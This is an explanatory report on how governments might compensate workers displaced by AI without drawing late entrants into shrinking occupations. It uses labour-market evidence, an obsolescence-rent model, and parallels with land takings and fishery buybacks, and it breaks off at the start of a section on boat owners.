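# Designing compensation for AI job displacement without rewarding late entry

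## Which workers lose jobs to AI, and what compensating them means

Compensation for AI job displacement is help, usually from public money, for people who lose work because employers now use artificial intelligence to do it. It can be cash, a top-up to a lower wage in the next job, or training. Displacement here means losing a job because the employer no longer needs the work, not because of anything the worker did.

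If a government announces a compensation scheme in advance, it can encourage people to enter or stay in occupations that are likely to shrink. How much this matters depends on how AI removes jobs, and the evidence on that is recent and partly in dispute.

### How the jobs disappear

An employer that needs fewer workers can lay some off or leave jobs unfilled when people retire or resign. Most American evidence up to the end of 2026 suggests that employers are leaving jobs unfilled, which affects beginners most.

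The most detailed figures come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month through June 2026. The researchers ranked occupations by "exposure", an estimate of how far a language model could take over an occupation's tasks, and divided the ranking into fifths. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15% a year earlier.

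Older workers show no such gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%, and the paper finds no sign of job loss across the economy as a whole. Monthly updates published since then by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab and ADP show similar results, with some noise. In the October 2026 update, employment in the most exposed fifth had fallen over the past year by 5.4% among young women and 3.1% among young men. But young women's employment also fell by 3.6% in the least exposed fifth, which AI does not obviously explain.

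Brynjolfsson and colleagues split the change in employment into hiring and separations (departures of any kind, including layoffs). Young workers' separation rates fell at least as much in exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones, so the gap that opened after 2022 came from hiring, not dismissals. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) reaches the same conclusion using government employment records. In the most exposed combinations of industry and state, employment of early-career workers fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared, mainly because employers hired fewer people aged 22 to 24. *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, a January 2026 article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, also attributes the decline to fewer people moving straight from outside the workforce into a job, not to layoffs.

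It is less certain that AI caused all this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, and their estimates shrink as they add controls. In their main regression, employment of the youngest group fell 18 percentage points further in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. Controlling for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves that gap to 9 points. Adding controls for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8 points, with a standard error of nearly 6, so the remaining gap could plausibly be due to chance. The education adjustment is hard to interpret because AI may be best at the textbook knowledge that degrees teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Some of the divergence also predates ChatGPT, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP records. Tucker estimates that monetary policy shocks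 may account for up to a quarter of the relative decline. The evidence for AI's role is that the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that it is concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

Other researchers see little effect. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the US government's monthly household survey to compare unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when graduates enter the job market, with earlier summers. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly compared with previous years, older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included graduates who want a job but are not searching, which raises the rate by nearly two points. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* likewise concludes that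 AI exposure does not seem to be the cause of the weakening job market for young graduates. They were more likely to work in jobs that need no degree in 2017 than they are now.

These findings conflict less than they first appear to, because a graduate who cannot find work as an analyst and takes a job in a shop is not unemployed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 points and earnings by 13% among new graduates in the most exposed subjects, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Even so, a 5-point fall ought to leave some trace in a household survey, and Fairlie and Wu find none that is statistically significant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider that survey too coarse or too imprecise for groups this narrow. For now, there is good evidence that entry-level hiring has fallen in exposed occupations, but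 not of how much of that fall AI caused.

Some layoffs do happen. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research on California that found suggestive signs of higher layoff rates among AI-exposed workers with degrees. In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, described in SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026), about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, though that question misses people who were never hired because of AI. US employers announced 75,321 job cuts from all causes in November 2026, the most for any November since 2022, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

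The balance between layoffs and lost hiring could also shift with the price of AI. Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulated a labour market of 300 people and 25 firms in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside humans. A firm dismisses a person when the wage it would save over twelve periods exceeds the cost of firing. When AI cost 70% of the human wage, people lost about 12 jobs on average, 7 through layoffs and 5 through hiring that went to AI. When AI cost the same as people, firms dismissed nobody, and all of the roughly 28 lost jobs came through hiring. The parameters are stylised and wages are fixed, so the numbers don't describe a real economy, but the mechanism is believable because firing costs money and a firm will pay that only if the replacement is much cheaper.

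The number of layoffs also depends on how fast demand for a skill falls. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) point out in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* that many people lose their jobs if demand drops sharply. If it drops gradually, there are fewer layoffs because some workers retire and newcomers go into other fields. But a promise of compensation could weaken newcomers' reason to choose other fields.

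### Why pay anyone

One reason to compensate displaced workers is fairness to people who trained in good faith. The gains from a new technology seldom go to the people it harms. Autor and Thompson observe in *Beyond Job Displacement* that new kinds of expertise usually reward different people from those whose expertise has lost its value: factory workers displaced by automation rarely became programmers. Wheelwrights, tailors and clockmakers spent decades mastering trades whose value collapsed in the Industrial Revolution, and half a century passed before working-class living standards began to rise.

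A school leaver choosing between work as an accounting clerk and as an inventory clerk in the 1980s could hardly have foreseen how differently computers would affect the two jobs. Autor and Thompson compare these occupations in America, where both looked likely to be eliminated by computers forty years ago. Accounting clerks' wages have since risen by 39% while their numbers fell by 32%. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% while their numbers grew by 175%. Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to which tasks the software took over. It removed the simple parts of the accounting clerk's job, so fewer people could do it, and the skilled parts of the inventory clerk's job, so many more people could.

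This uncertainty also supports the insurance argument for compensation. Workers can rarely buy insurance against the decline of their occupation, because many would claim at once and the people who knew most about the danger would be the first to buy. They also cannot spread the risk across several careers, as an investor can across several assets. A government can spread it over all taxpayers and many years. But insurance covers risks that are still uncertain when the cover begins, so someone who joins an occupation after its decline is common knowledge has a weaker claim.

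The third reason for compensation is political: it can win the consent of people who would otherwise try to stop the spread of AI. Dynan and colleagues cite a Pew survey in which 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and 10% were more excited than concerned, and they acknowledge that public resistance might slow its spread. Unlike the other two reasons, this one favours people who are able to obstruct the change, and they may not be the people who lost most or who trained in good faith.

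One objection is that workers who lose their jobs for other reasons get no special compensation. A worker whose employer lost a contract, or whose shop closed when customers' tastes changed, has the same rent to pay and may have trained in equally good faith. The arguments from fairness and insurance apply to these workers too, so neither justifies singling out AI. A government could accept this and cover every displaced worker whatever the cause, which costs more but removes the need to prove that AI was responsible. Or it could reply that AI will hit so many occupations at once that the usual routes back into work will close. That may come true, but the payroll records through June 2026 do not show it. The remaining argument, from consent, does single out AI, but a government that compensates only workers displaced by AI should expect other displaced workers to notice the difference in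 treatment.

### Two claims adjusters

A claims adjuster works out how much an insurance company should pay on a claim. Suppose a government announces that it will pay $30,000 to any adjuster who loses their job to AI. Some weeks later, an insurer replaces two adjusters with software. One joined the company ten years ago, and the other joined last month, after the announcement.

The ten-year adjuster is an incumbent, someone already working in an occupation when its decline or the compensation scheme becomes public. The newer one is a late entrant, who joined after either was publicly known. If both collect $30,000, next year's job applicants can see that they could join late and still be paid. If only the incumbent collects, the scheme needs a cutoff date and some proof of who was working in the occupation by then. Proposals already use this distinction. For example, Anthropic (2026), the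 company that makes the AI model Claude, would give incumbents in the most exposed occupations early access to publicly seeded investment accounts.

Some workers don't fit these labels neatly. Someone who became an adjuster in 2024 joined after ChatGPT's release but before any compensation scheme, so whether they count as late depends on whether the cutoff is the threat of AI or the promise of compensation. A student who began a degree in 2021 and looked for a first job in 2026 trained in good faith but entered the field late or not at all. The payroll evidence suggests that AI has so far hurt people like this student most. Yet a scheme that pays only people who lose a job would pay the student nothing.

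Compensation is any payment or service that a person receives because of a displacement loss. A buyout is a payment to an owner or worker for permanently giving something up, such as a fishing boat, a quota, a licence or a job. The recipient may not have lost anything yet, because the money pays for leaving. A transition fund is money that a government sets aside for workers or places facing the planned or expected decline of an industry. Coalfields are the usual example, and the money may go to new businesses as well as miners.

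### Entering, staying and collecting anyway

The worry about late entry covers three behaviours that do different kinds of damage. Some people join the occupation because of the payment (induced entry). Some who are already there turn down other work because of it (induced staying). Others join late but would have joined anyway, so the payment is a windfall for them.

Suppose 1,000 people become claims adjusters in the year after the announcement, and 900 of them would have done so without it. If all of them later lose their jobs and collect $30,000 each, late entrants cost the scheme $30 million, of which $27 million goes to people whose choice it did not change. Whether that $27 million is a mistake depends on why the government is paying. Under the insurance argument, these 900 took a known risk, perhaps for a wage that already allowed for it. The other 100 are a different problem, because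 the scheme drew them into the wrong occupation. An official who assumed the money had drawn in all 1,000 would overstate induced entry tenfold. An official could also miss induced entry entirely. If 1,500 people joined in the year before the announcement, entry has fallen by a third, but the scheme has still drawn in 100 people. Measuring induced entry therefore requires an estimate of how many people would have joined without the promise.

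The ten-year adjuster illustrates induced staying. Suppose another employer offers her a job. If she takes it, she forfeits any claim to compensation. If she waits, there is, say, an even chance that her insurer will lay her off within the year. Waiting is then worth $15,000 to her on average, so she should refuse any offer that isn't at least that much better than her present job. A year later she may be looking for work alongside all her former colleagues. A rule that excludes late entrants doesn't prevent this, because she is an incumbent and already qualifies.

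With AI, a promise of compensation may cause more problems by encouraging workers to stay in exposed occupations than by encouraging new people to enter them. New workers need an employer to hire them, and employers in these occupations are hiring fewer beginners. The promise could still persuade people to train and apply for the work, so its effect on entry might appear in course enrolments and job applications well before it appeared in employment.

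## How a promised payment changes who enters an occupation

When people expect an occupation to disappear, fewer of them enter it and employers have to pay more to fill posts, even before any government offers compensation. A promise of compensation weakens that response, so its effect on entry depends on how strongly the threat was deterring people.

### Entry when there is no payment

Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Obsolescence Rents*, modelled an occupation that may collapse at an uncertain date. Working lives in the model have two periods, and a person picks an occupation when young and keeps it for both. She joins if

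(w − ϑ) + δ(E[w′] − ϑ) > 0

Here w is the current wage and E[w′] is the wage a worker expects in the second period. ϑ (theta) is how much she dislikes the job compared with her next-best option, expressed in money. δ (delta) is the discount factor, a number below 1 that people multiply later pay by to get its value to them now. People differ in ϑ, so higher lifetime pay draws more of them into the occupation, and the wage falls as the workforce grows.

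At first everyone expects demand to stay the same. Then they learn that a technology may arrive and cut demand, with probability λ in each period. Cavounidis and colleagues call the stage between this news and the technology's arrival "anticipatory dread".

Take claims adjusters again, with invented figures in thousands of dollars a year. Each period is half a career. Adjusters earn 60, and δ is 0.8, so a new adjuster who expects no change values her lifetime pay at 60 + 0.8 × 60 = 108. Now she learns that there is a 40% chance (λ = 0.4) that AI will cut the wage to 30 in the second half of her career. Her expected later wage drops to 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 30 = 48, and the total drops to 98.4. Someone who found the job barely worthwhile at 108 will now choose something else. To attract as many entrants as before, the wage w has to satisfy

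w + 0.8 × (0.6w + 0.4 × 30) = 108

which gives w = 66.5. The extra 6.5 is the obsolescence rent, the additional wage an occupation must pay to attract workers who expect it may disappear. For a new entrant it isn't a bonus, because on average it only makes up for the expected loss.

Employers would pay the full 6.5 only if they kept as many adjusters as before. Normally they would cut some jobs as the wage rose, and the wage would settle between 60 and 66.5. The model also assumes that people care only about average pay. Anyone who dislikes risk would want more than 66.5.

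When the technology arrives, the wage at first falls below its long-run level because the occupation still has a generation of older workers who joined when demand was high and cannot leave. As they retire and few people replace them, the wage partly recovers.

To explain why the workforce ages, Cavounidis and colleagues let each worker change occupation in mid-career with probability π. A young person then joins if

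ϑ ≤ (w + δ(1 − π)E[w′]) / (1 + δ(1 − π))

An older person who is free to move joins if ϑ ≤ w, because she will retire before the next period and so doesn't face its risk. With an even chance of moving (π = 0.5), the wage that attracts the original number of young adjusters is 63.9. At that wage the job is just worthwhile for young people with a ϑ of 60, as it was before the threat, but it is now also worthwhile for older people with a ϑ of up to 63.9. The older group therefore grows while the young group stays the same size. If employers also cut jobs, the wage is lower than 63.9 and the young group shrinks. A GBH radio report (2024) applied this reasoning to truck driving. Young people stay away because the job could soon disappear, and the shortage of drivers pushes wages up. Lang, one of the four economists, explained that an older worker in a worse-paid job might then join for the high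 wages.

### Teamsters, truckers and computing students

Teamsters drove the horse-drawn wagons that carried goods around American cities until motor trucks replaced them. Cavounidis and colleagues date the "period of dread" before trucks took over from about 1910, when roughly 10,000 trucks were registered in the country, to about 1919, after people had seen what trucks could do in the First World War. They counted 421,983 teamsters in the 1910 census, 350,657 in 1920 and 177,815 in 1930. About a sixth of the jobs disappeared before trucks took over the work, and about half of the rest disappeared in the following decade.

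Individuals' records linked across censuses show who joined and who left. Men in other jobs who were 20 in 1910 were about 66% as likely to be teamsters ten years later as men of that age had been in the previous decade. Young men who were already teamsters were about 80% as likely to stay as before, while the oldest workers both joined and stayed at higher rates. Among labourers, whose jobs did not collapse, age made much less difference. The higher entry rate among older men is the most telling result. A lack of recruits and of better options for experienced workers can make a shrinking occupation older, but doesn't explain why more men joined near the end of their careers.

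The wage evidence is weaker. In five cities, teamsters' union wages rose by 8.1% relative to other trades between 1913–1916 and 1919, then fell by 19.8% the following year. The rise is only marginally significant, and the war may have increased demand for haulage. Cavounidis and colleagues respond that railway freight tonnage was almost flat from 1916 to 1920 apart from a dip in 1919, but rail tonnage is a loose guide to the demand for wagons in city streets. Comparable wage records also begin only in 1913, three years into the period of dread, so they don't show what wages were before it began.

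An earlier version of the paper, by Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues (2023), includes dressmakers and milliners, whose customers turned to ready-made clothes. Between 1900 and 1910 the number of women in these trades still grew slightly, but young women were already turning away from them. The share of employed 25-year-old women who worked in these trades fell from 8.59% to 5.01%, while the share among employed women over 55 fell only from 5.27% to 4.82%. In the next decade the trades lost almost half their workers.

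For recent decades, Cavounidis and colleagues used the risk scores of Frey and Osborne, who in 2013 estimated how likely computers were to take over each of 702 occupations by 2030. Across 301 large American occupations from 2005 to 2019, moving from a risk of 0 to a risk of 1 was associated with employment growing 3.5% a year more slowly and weekly earnings 0.37% a year faster. Average age also rose faster in the riskier occupations. If employers had simply wanted fewer people, earnings should have fallen, so the researchers conclude that workers were staying away. When they kept only occupations that had grown between 2005 and 2013, to exclude those already hit by computers, the gaps shrank to 2.3% and 0.21%.

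Software can also make an occupation smaller and better paid by changing its tasks, as it did for Autor and Thompson's accounting clerks, so the same figures could arise even if nobody feared for the occupation's future. Cavounidis and colleagues controlled for education, age and other characteristics to account for changes in who does the work. With these controls, the earnings effect in individual data for the whole period fell from 0.32% to 0.14% a year and was no longer statistically significant, although from 2013 onwards it stayed at about 0.9%. The controls adjust for differences between workers but not for changes in the job's tasks, so the computerised occupations are weaker support for the model than the teamsters are.

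Self-driving vehicles may now put truck drivers in the teamsters' position. Cavounidis and colleagues compared entry into trucking in 2015 to 2018 with entry in 2005 and 2006, relative to similar jobs that computers threaten less, such as cooking and construction management. Entry among men aged 30 to 45 fell sharply relative to those jobs, and entry among older men rose, except close to retirement. But entry among men of 30 and under, who have the most to lose, fell no more than it did in those jobs. This may be because many young men expect to drive for only a few years, so a collapse in twenty years would not hurt them.

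Where training is long, young people do appear to respond to job prospects. According to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), computer and information science enrolment declined for a second year in autumn 2026, falling by 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% at graduate level. Total undergraduate enrolment grew by 0.6%, and enrolment in health subjects at four-year colleges grew by 6.2%. Jacob Light of Stanford's Hoover Institution, whose research is described in The Next Web's *US computer-science enrolment just fell for the first time in 20 years*, found that computer science's share of enrolment across 1,019 colleges fell in 2025–26 for the first time in about two decades. Light regards this as a warning sign, not as proof that AI was responsible.

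There are other reasons for caution about attributing the fall in computer science enrolment to AI. The National Student Clearinghouse doesn't ask students why they choose a subject, its research director said in a briefing covered by Higher Ed Dive. Some students have moved to related subjects, and the Clearinghouse counted nearly 80,000 in data science or data analytics by autumn 2025. The fall also follows a boom. At the University of Tennessee, the number of computer science undergraduates rose from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024 before dropping to 555 (MarketWatch, 2026). *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025) found that 79% of the high-school students surveyed said generative AI had not changed their minds about studying computing. AI could still explain a 12% fall, since only a minority would need to change course.

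Even with these qualifications, students do seem to consider job prospects. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in *Fortune* about a Goldman Sachs study of students' choices, calls the move away from computer science rational. But hiring of junior software developers had already slowed by then (ABC News, *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science*, 2026). Students were therefore reacting to an existing shortage of jobs as well as a possible future collapse, and the enrolment figures can't separate the two.

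### Adding a payment

Cavounidis and colleagues do not consider compensation, and the extension that follows is not theirs. It needs only one more term. Suppose the government promises an amount C to anyone who loses out when the technology arrives. The entrant will receive it with probability λ, and only in the second period, so it is worth δλC to her when she chooses. She now joins if

(w − ϑ) + δ(E[w′] + λC − ϑ) > 0

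In the adjuster example δλ is 0.32, so every extra 1 of promised compensation adds 0.32 to the value of joining. The wage that attracts the original number of entrants then falls as the promise grows:

| Promised payment C | Wage needed | Lifetime pay if demand holds | Lifetime pay if demand collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.5 | 119.7 | 90.5 |
| 15 | 63.2 | 113.8 | 99.2 |
| 30 | 60.0 | 108.0 | 108.0 |

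(Lifetime pay is the first-period wage plus 0.8 times the sum of the second-period wage and any payment.) At C = 30, the payment covers the whole wage drop from 60 to 30, so the two right-hand columns are equal and the entrant can ignore the threat of collapse. This holds for any value of λ, so full compensation restores entry to its earlier level even if the collapse is almost certain.

A promised payment draws too many people into the occupation. When the work has a 40% chance of losing half its value, fewer people should train for it, and the extra pay workers require for that risk discourages employers from hiring more. Once the government promises compensation of C = 30, employers can hire at a wage of 60 as if there were no risk, while taxpayers bear it. The extra entrants also make the collapse worse, because more people are stuck in the occupation when demand falls. The wage then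 drops below 30, and the government must pay each worker more than 30 to make them whole.

A C of 30 means $30,000 a year for half a career, or $600,000 over twenty years. The adjusters were promised a single payment of $30,000. Spread over the same twenty years, that is $1,500 a year, which lowers the wage needed only from $66,500 to $66,200 and would hardly affect anyone choosing a career.

A promised payment could affect someone choosing a job for the next few months. If a person can start as an adjuster without much training, and there is a 40% chance that AI will remove the job within a year, the promise is worth about $12,000 on top of a year's pay of $60,000. Late entry is therefore most likely in occupations that people can join quickly and that seem likely to disappear soon. Entrants to these occupations also lose the least when the job ends, because they have invested the least.

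Any help that makes a collapse less painful also makes the occupation more attractive to join, so retraining can have the same effect as cash. In the model, giving workers a 50% chance of switching occupations mid-career lowers the wage needed to attract them from 66.5 to 63.9, about as much as a C of 12 does. But for workers who can move, retraining replaces the loss with other work, so more of its cost is recovered as output.

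The rent also makes it harder to decide who deserves compensation. Suppose a woman became an adjuster at a wage of 66.5, after the threat was common knowledge but before anyone had promised compensation. AI arrives, her pay drops to 30, and the government then decides to pay displaced adjusters 30 each. Her lifetime pay comes to 66.5 + 0.8 × (30 + 30) = 114.5, compared with 108 if the occupation had never been under threat. She ends up with more because her employer had already paid her for taking the risk, and the government then compensated her for the loss as well.

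Someone who joins after the promise, by contrast, earns 60 if wages have had time to adjust, and the compensation is her only protection against displacement. Double payment arises when the government compensates people it had promised nothing, or when wages are slow to fall after a promise. But after a few surprise payments, entrants will count on the next one, which is the worry about repeated buyouts in fisheries.

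Incumbents also collect the rent, because employers in the model pay everyone in the occupation the same wage. The adjuster who joined ten years ago at $60,000 a year needed no extra pay to join, but she earns up to $66,500 a year until the collapse. If the collapse comes five years after the news, she will have received up to $32,500 more than she expected when she started. That offsets part of her loss, so a scheme that replaced all her lost wages would overpay her by that amount. If the collapse comes within a year, the offset is at most $6,500. Both amounts are small next to a loss of $30,000 a year for the rest of her career.

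### The parallel with land

Economists encountered this problem earlier with compulsory purchase. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the government will need an owner's land for a road. Building a house there would cost 80, and the house would be worth 100 if it stood. Its expected value is 60, so it isn't worth building. If the government promises to pay the full value of whatever stands on the land, the owner gets 100 either way and builds. The country loses 20 on average.

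Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984), in *The Taking of Land*, showed that when the government's decision to take land doesn't depend on how owners use it, paying nothing is efficient and paying full compensation is not. Training for an occupation corresponds to building a house on land the government might take. The parallel applies only to what people do once they know of the risk, since no payment can influence building or training that was finished before anyone foresaw it.

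The independence condition is harder to meet with AI because the obsolescence rent gives employers a reason to automate sooner. Promising compensation lowers that rent, which may delay the collapse the compensation insures against. Blume and colleagues found that when investors' choices can affect whether the taking happens, neither zero nor full compensation is efficient in general. The zero-compensation result is therefore a weak argument for paying displaced workers nothing, but the warning about full compensation still applies.

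Miceli (2007), in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, disputes even that warning. In that paper, landowners authorise how much land the government acquires, and the compensation rule doesn't affect how much they build. The objection is important for a community voting on its own road, but it applies poorly to occupations, because a student choosing a course has no vote on whether insurers buy software.

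### Helping workers who are already there

Diamond (1982), in *Protection, Trade Adjustment Assistance, and Income Distribution*, thought the comparison with land worth exploring, but his model starts with people who already work in a declining industry. They are skilled in their present trade but would be beginners elsewhere, and moving would cost some of them more than others. The government can subsidise the industry's output, which raises wages for those who stay. It can also subsidise moving, which is the purpose of adjustment assistance.

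Each policy distorts people's choices if the government uses it alone. Suppose, with invented figures again, that a shoe worker earns 30 in the declining industry and could earn 50 elsewhere. She leaves if moving costs her less than 20. If a subsidy raises her present wage to 40, she leaves only if moving costs less than 10, and too many people stay. If the government also pays half of her moving costs, a move that costs 20 costs her only 10, so she again leaves whenever the full cost is less than 20. The same people move as would have moved without help, and both movers and stayers are better off.

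Diamond found that if a government concerned about poorer workers can use only wage support or only moving subsidies, it should still use the one available and accept some distortion. Wage support alone leaves the industry larger than it would be without intervention, and moving subsidies alone leave it smaller. Compensation that an adjuster loses by resigning also tends to keep the industry larger. Diamond's result suggests combining it with help for people who leave early, so that the two incentives offset each other.

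He thought extra entrants were "unlikely to be a real issue" in an industry in serious decline. That was reasonable for Massachusetts shoe factories in the 1970s, because young people could see them closing. It fits less well where the threat is public but demand has not yet fallen. For example, people kept becoming teamsters throughout the 1910s.

Diamond also considered workers who see the decline coming, the case most relevant to late entrants. If one industry pays 80 in the first period and 40 in the second, and another pays 60 in both, then, ignoring interest, both pay 120 in total and people are indifferent between them. Workers in the declining industry earn a third less in the second period, but they can spend as much as anyone else because they have savings from the first. Diamond therefore saw no reason to redistribute money to them, although an official comparing wages would want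 to help. The high early wage compensates them for the decline, as the obsolescence rent does, but without the uncertainty.

Diamond also noticed that people with low moving costs are best suited to an industry that may shrink, because they can leave easily. If the government paid all moving costs, they would lose that advantage and the industry would no longer attract them in particular. He suggested that this picture might fit workers on the Alaska pipeline but called it unrealistic for the shoe workers. A late entrant to an AI-exposed occupation is closer to the pipeline worker only if she both knew the risk and earned a higher wage for taking it.

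### Where the model may not fit

The model assumes that anyone who wants to join an occupation can do so, and that the wage adjusts. But employers in AI-exposed occupations may have more applicants than posts, as the fall in entry-level hiring suggests. Where they do, a promised payment lengthens the queue without adding workers. There would also be little rent, because employers with plenty of applicants have no reason to raise pay. A late entrant who joined at an ordinary wage during a hiring slump has not received the first of the two payments described above, so compensating her would not pay her twice, although she still took a known risk.

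An occupation can lose its young workers because young people stay away or because employers turn them away. Pay rises in the first case and falls in the second, so wages help to separate the two. Before assuming that incumbents or late entrants have earned a rent, the designer of a scheme should check whether relative pay in the occupation has risen since the threat became public. The designer should also rule out that the rise came from a change in tasks, as it did for accounting clerks.

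People also have to know about a promised payment and believe it will be made. The evidence on teamsters, truckers and students concerns reactions to a threat, which people hear about from newspapers and friends. But a school leaver may never hear of a compensation scheme, and a future government may cancel it. If entrants think there is a 50% chance that the government will pay, a promised 30 is worth 15 to them, and the wage needed is 63.2 instead of 60. Well-publicised, long-standing schemes should therefore affect entry more than new ones.

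People also differ in how likely they think a collapse is. Cavounidis and colleagues point out that those who join a threatened occupation tend to think it unlikely. A promised payment (C) of 30 is worth 2.4 to someone who puts the chance (λ) at 10% and 16.8 to someone who puts it at 70%. A promise therefore disproportionately draws in people who expect to claim it, and a government that forecasts the cost from the people already in the occupation will underestimate it.

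Finally, too few people may be entering. Someone without savings may be unable to borrow for a course or get through a bad year, even in an occupation that is worth joining on average. Diamond warned that when workers cannot insure their future wages, an unregulated market "has no privileged claim to efficiency", and that redistribution's side effects on entry might even help. In the adjuster example, if people who dislike risk demand 70 to join when the average loss justifies only 66.5, a modest C would bring entry closer to the efficient level, so the economic case against full compensation does not rule out partial compensation.

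Yet a promise to pay after a collapse does little for a person who can't afford the training now. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) describes how AI could make this problem worse. Automating junior tasks shifts a career's earnings to later in life, which lowers the present value of occupations that depend on experience. Fewer people enter them, the supply of experienced workers shrinks, and total output falls in the long run if the automation saved little money. The paper nevertheless finds the transition Pareto efficient, meaning that no change could make some people better off without making others worse off, so low entry alone does not prove that the government should raise it. If the government does want more people to enter such an occupation, help with training costs or low starting pay would reach them when they need it, while compensation for losing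 the job would come years too late.

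## What buyouts of fishing boats, quotas and licences show about entry

Economists have studied expected compensation more directly in fishing than in any other industry. For decades governments have paid owners to give up boats and licences, sometimes more than once in the same fishery, so owners have had time to learn that a payment may come. The theory of how owners should respond to that prospect is well developed, but most of the measurements cover what they did after the government had paid them.

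### Why governments buy boats

Nobody owns a fish in the sea until someone catches it. A regulator can cap the year's total catch, but if anyone may take part, every owner has a reason to buy a faster boat and reach the fish first. People keep buying boats as long as a share of the catch covers the cost, and the fleet grows too large for the fish stock. American policy once encouraged this growth through the 1976 fisheries act, which aimed to expand the country's fleet and displace foreign boats within 200 miles of the coast. By 1993 employment on US fishing vessels had risen by 60%, according to *Commercial Fishing* (Read and Buck, 1997), and by 1995 the government classed 56 of 201 US fish stocks as overused.

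Fisheries writers usually call a buyout a buyback, which may cover the boat, the licence or both. Squires, Joseph and Groves explain in *Buybacks in fisheries* that governments usually want to shrink the fleet to fit the catch and let the fish recover, and often also to compensate people whom tighter rules would hurt. Participation is nearly always voluntary. Most programmes use a reverse auction, in which owners name the price they would accept and the government takes the lowest offers. Central governments have paid most of the cost, though in some fisheries the remaining owners repay a public loan through a levy on their catch.

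### The same buyout, expected and unexpected

Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2005), in *Subsidies, buybacks, and sustainable fisheries*, argued that once fishermen anticipate buyouts, the payments generally harm both the fishery's economic performance and the fish. Many officials and economists regarded buyouts as one of the few useful fishing subsidies. Munro and Clark, in *Fishing Capacity and Resource Management Objectives*, use a hypothetical fishery to explain why anticipated buyouts do this harm.

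Suppose a regulator allows a catch of 10,000 tonnes of fish a year. Each boat can catch a tonne a day for up to 200 days a year, so 50 boats are enough. A boat costs $500,000, never wears out and has no other use. Fish sell for $1,000 a tonne and cost $500 a tonne to catch, so the fleet earns $5 million a year however many boats share the work. At an interest rate of 10%, that income is worth $55 million today, counting this year's.

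Suppose first that nobody expects a buyout. People buy boats until the price of a boat equals its share of the $55 million, which happens at 110 boats. The 60 surplus boats cost $30 million and add nothing to the catch.

In the tenth year the government unexpectedly announces that it will cut the fleet to 50 and admit no more boats. Each boat in a fleet of 50 will earn a fiftieth of $55 million, or $1.1 million, so no owner will sell for less. The government buys 60 boats for $66 million. Each boat was worth $500,000 the day before, so every owner gains $600,000, including those who stay. The $30 million spent on surplus boats is lost, but the buyout does no further damage.

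Now suppose that buyers know from the start what the government will do.

1. Each buyer knows that a boat will be worth $1.1 million in ten years, whether she sells it or keeps fishing.
2. At 10% interest, $1.1 million in ten years is worth about $424,000 today.
3. A $500,000 boat therefore really costs her about $76,000.
4. The fleet's profits up to the buyout are worth $35.7 million today, which covers that $76,000 for about 470 boats. (Munro and Clark print 476, because of a small arithmetical slip.)

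The country now spends $235 million on boats to do work that $25 million worth could do, and the government's bill rises from $66 million to more than $460 million. Munro and Sumaila (2002), in *The impact of subsidies upon fisheries management and sustainability*, describe the expected payment as a hidden subsidy worth 85% of each boat's price.

Real owners don't have perfect foresight, as Munro and Clark acknowledge. The example also makes the less obvious assumption that the government will pay $1.1 million a boat no matter how many boats turn up. The last two rows of this table extend the example by relaxing each assumption in turn.

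| What buyers expect | Boats bought | Spent on surplus boats | Government's bill in year ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| No buyout, and none comes | 110 | $30 million | None |
| No buyout, but one comes | 110 | $30 million | $66 million |
| A certain buyout at $1.1 million a boat | 470 | $210 million | $462 million |
| An even chance of that buyout | 160 | $55 million | $121 million if it happens |
| A certain buyout with a fixed budget of $66 million | 160 | $55 million | $66 million |

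With an even chance of a buyout, the payment is worth only $212,000 today, so a boat costs a net $288,000 and far fewer people buy one. Buyers also count half of the profits from later years, in case no buyout comes. With a fixed budget, the buyers as a group can expect $66 million in ten years, which is worth about $25 million today and pays for about 50 extra boats. A promise to pay for each boat has no such limit, because each new boat adds a claim to another $1.1 million. A promise of $30,000 to every claims adjuster who loses a job to AI also has no limit on its total cost.

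The government could announce from the start that it will never buy a boat, but owners have little reason to believe it. Once 110 boats are competing for a catch that 50 could take, a buyout will look worthwhile to the government of the day. Economists call this time inconsistency, because the government will later want to break the promise it makes today. In *Buyback Subsidies, the Time Consistency Problem, and the ITQ Alternative*, Clark, Munro and colleagues considered whether individual transferable quotas (ITQs) would solve the problem. ITQs give each owner a tradable share of the catch, so owners don't need to race for it. They concluded that a government can't count on quotas to solve the problem entirely, and suggested that it may need to combine them with taxes.

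### What boat owners did

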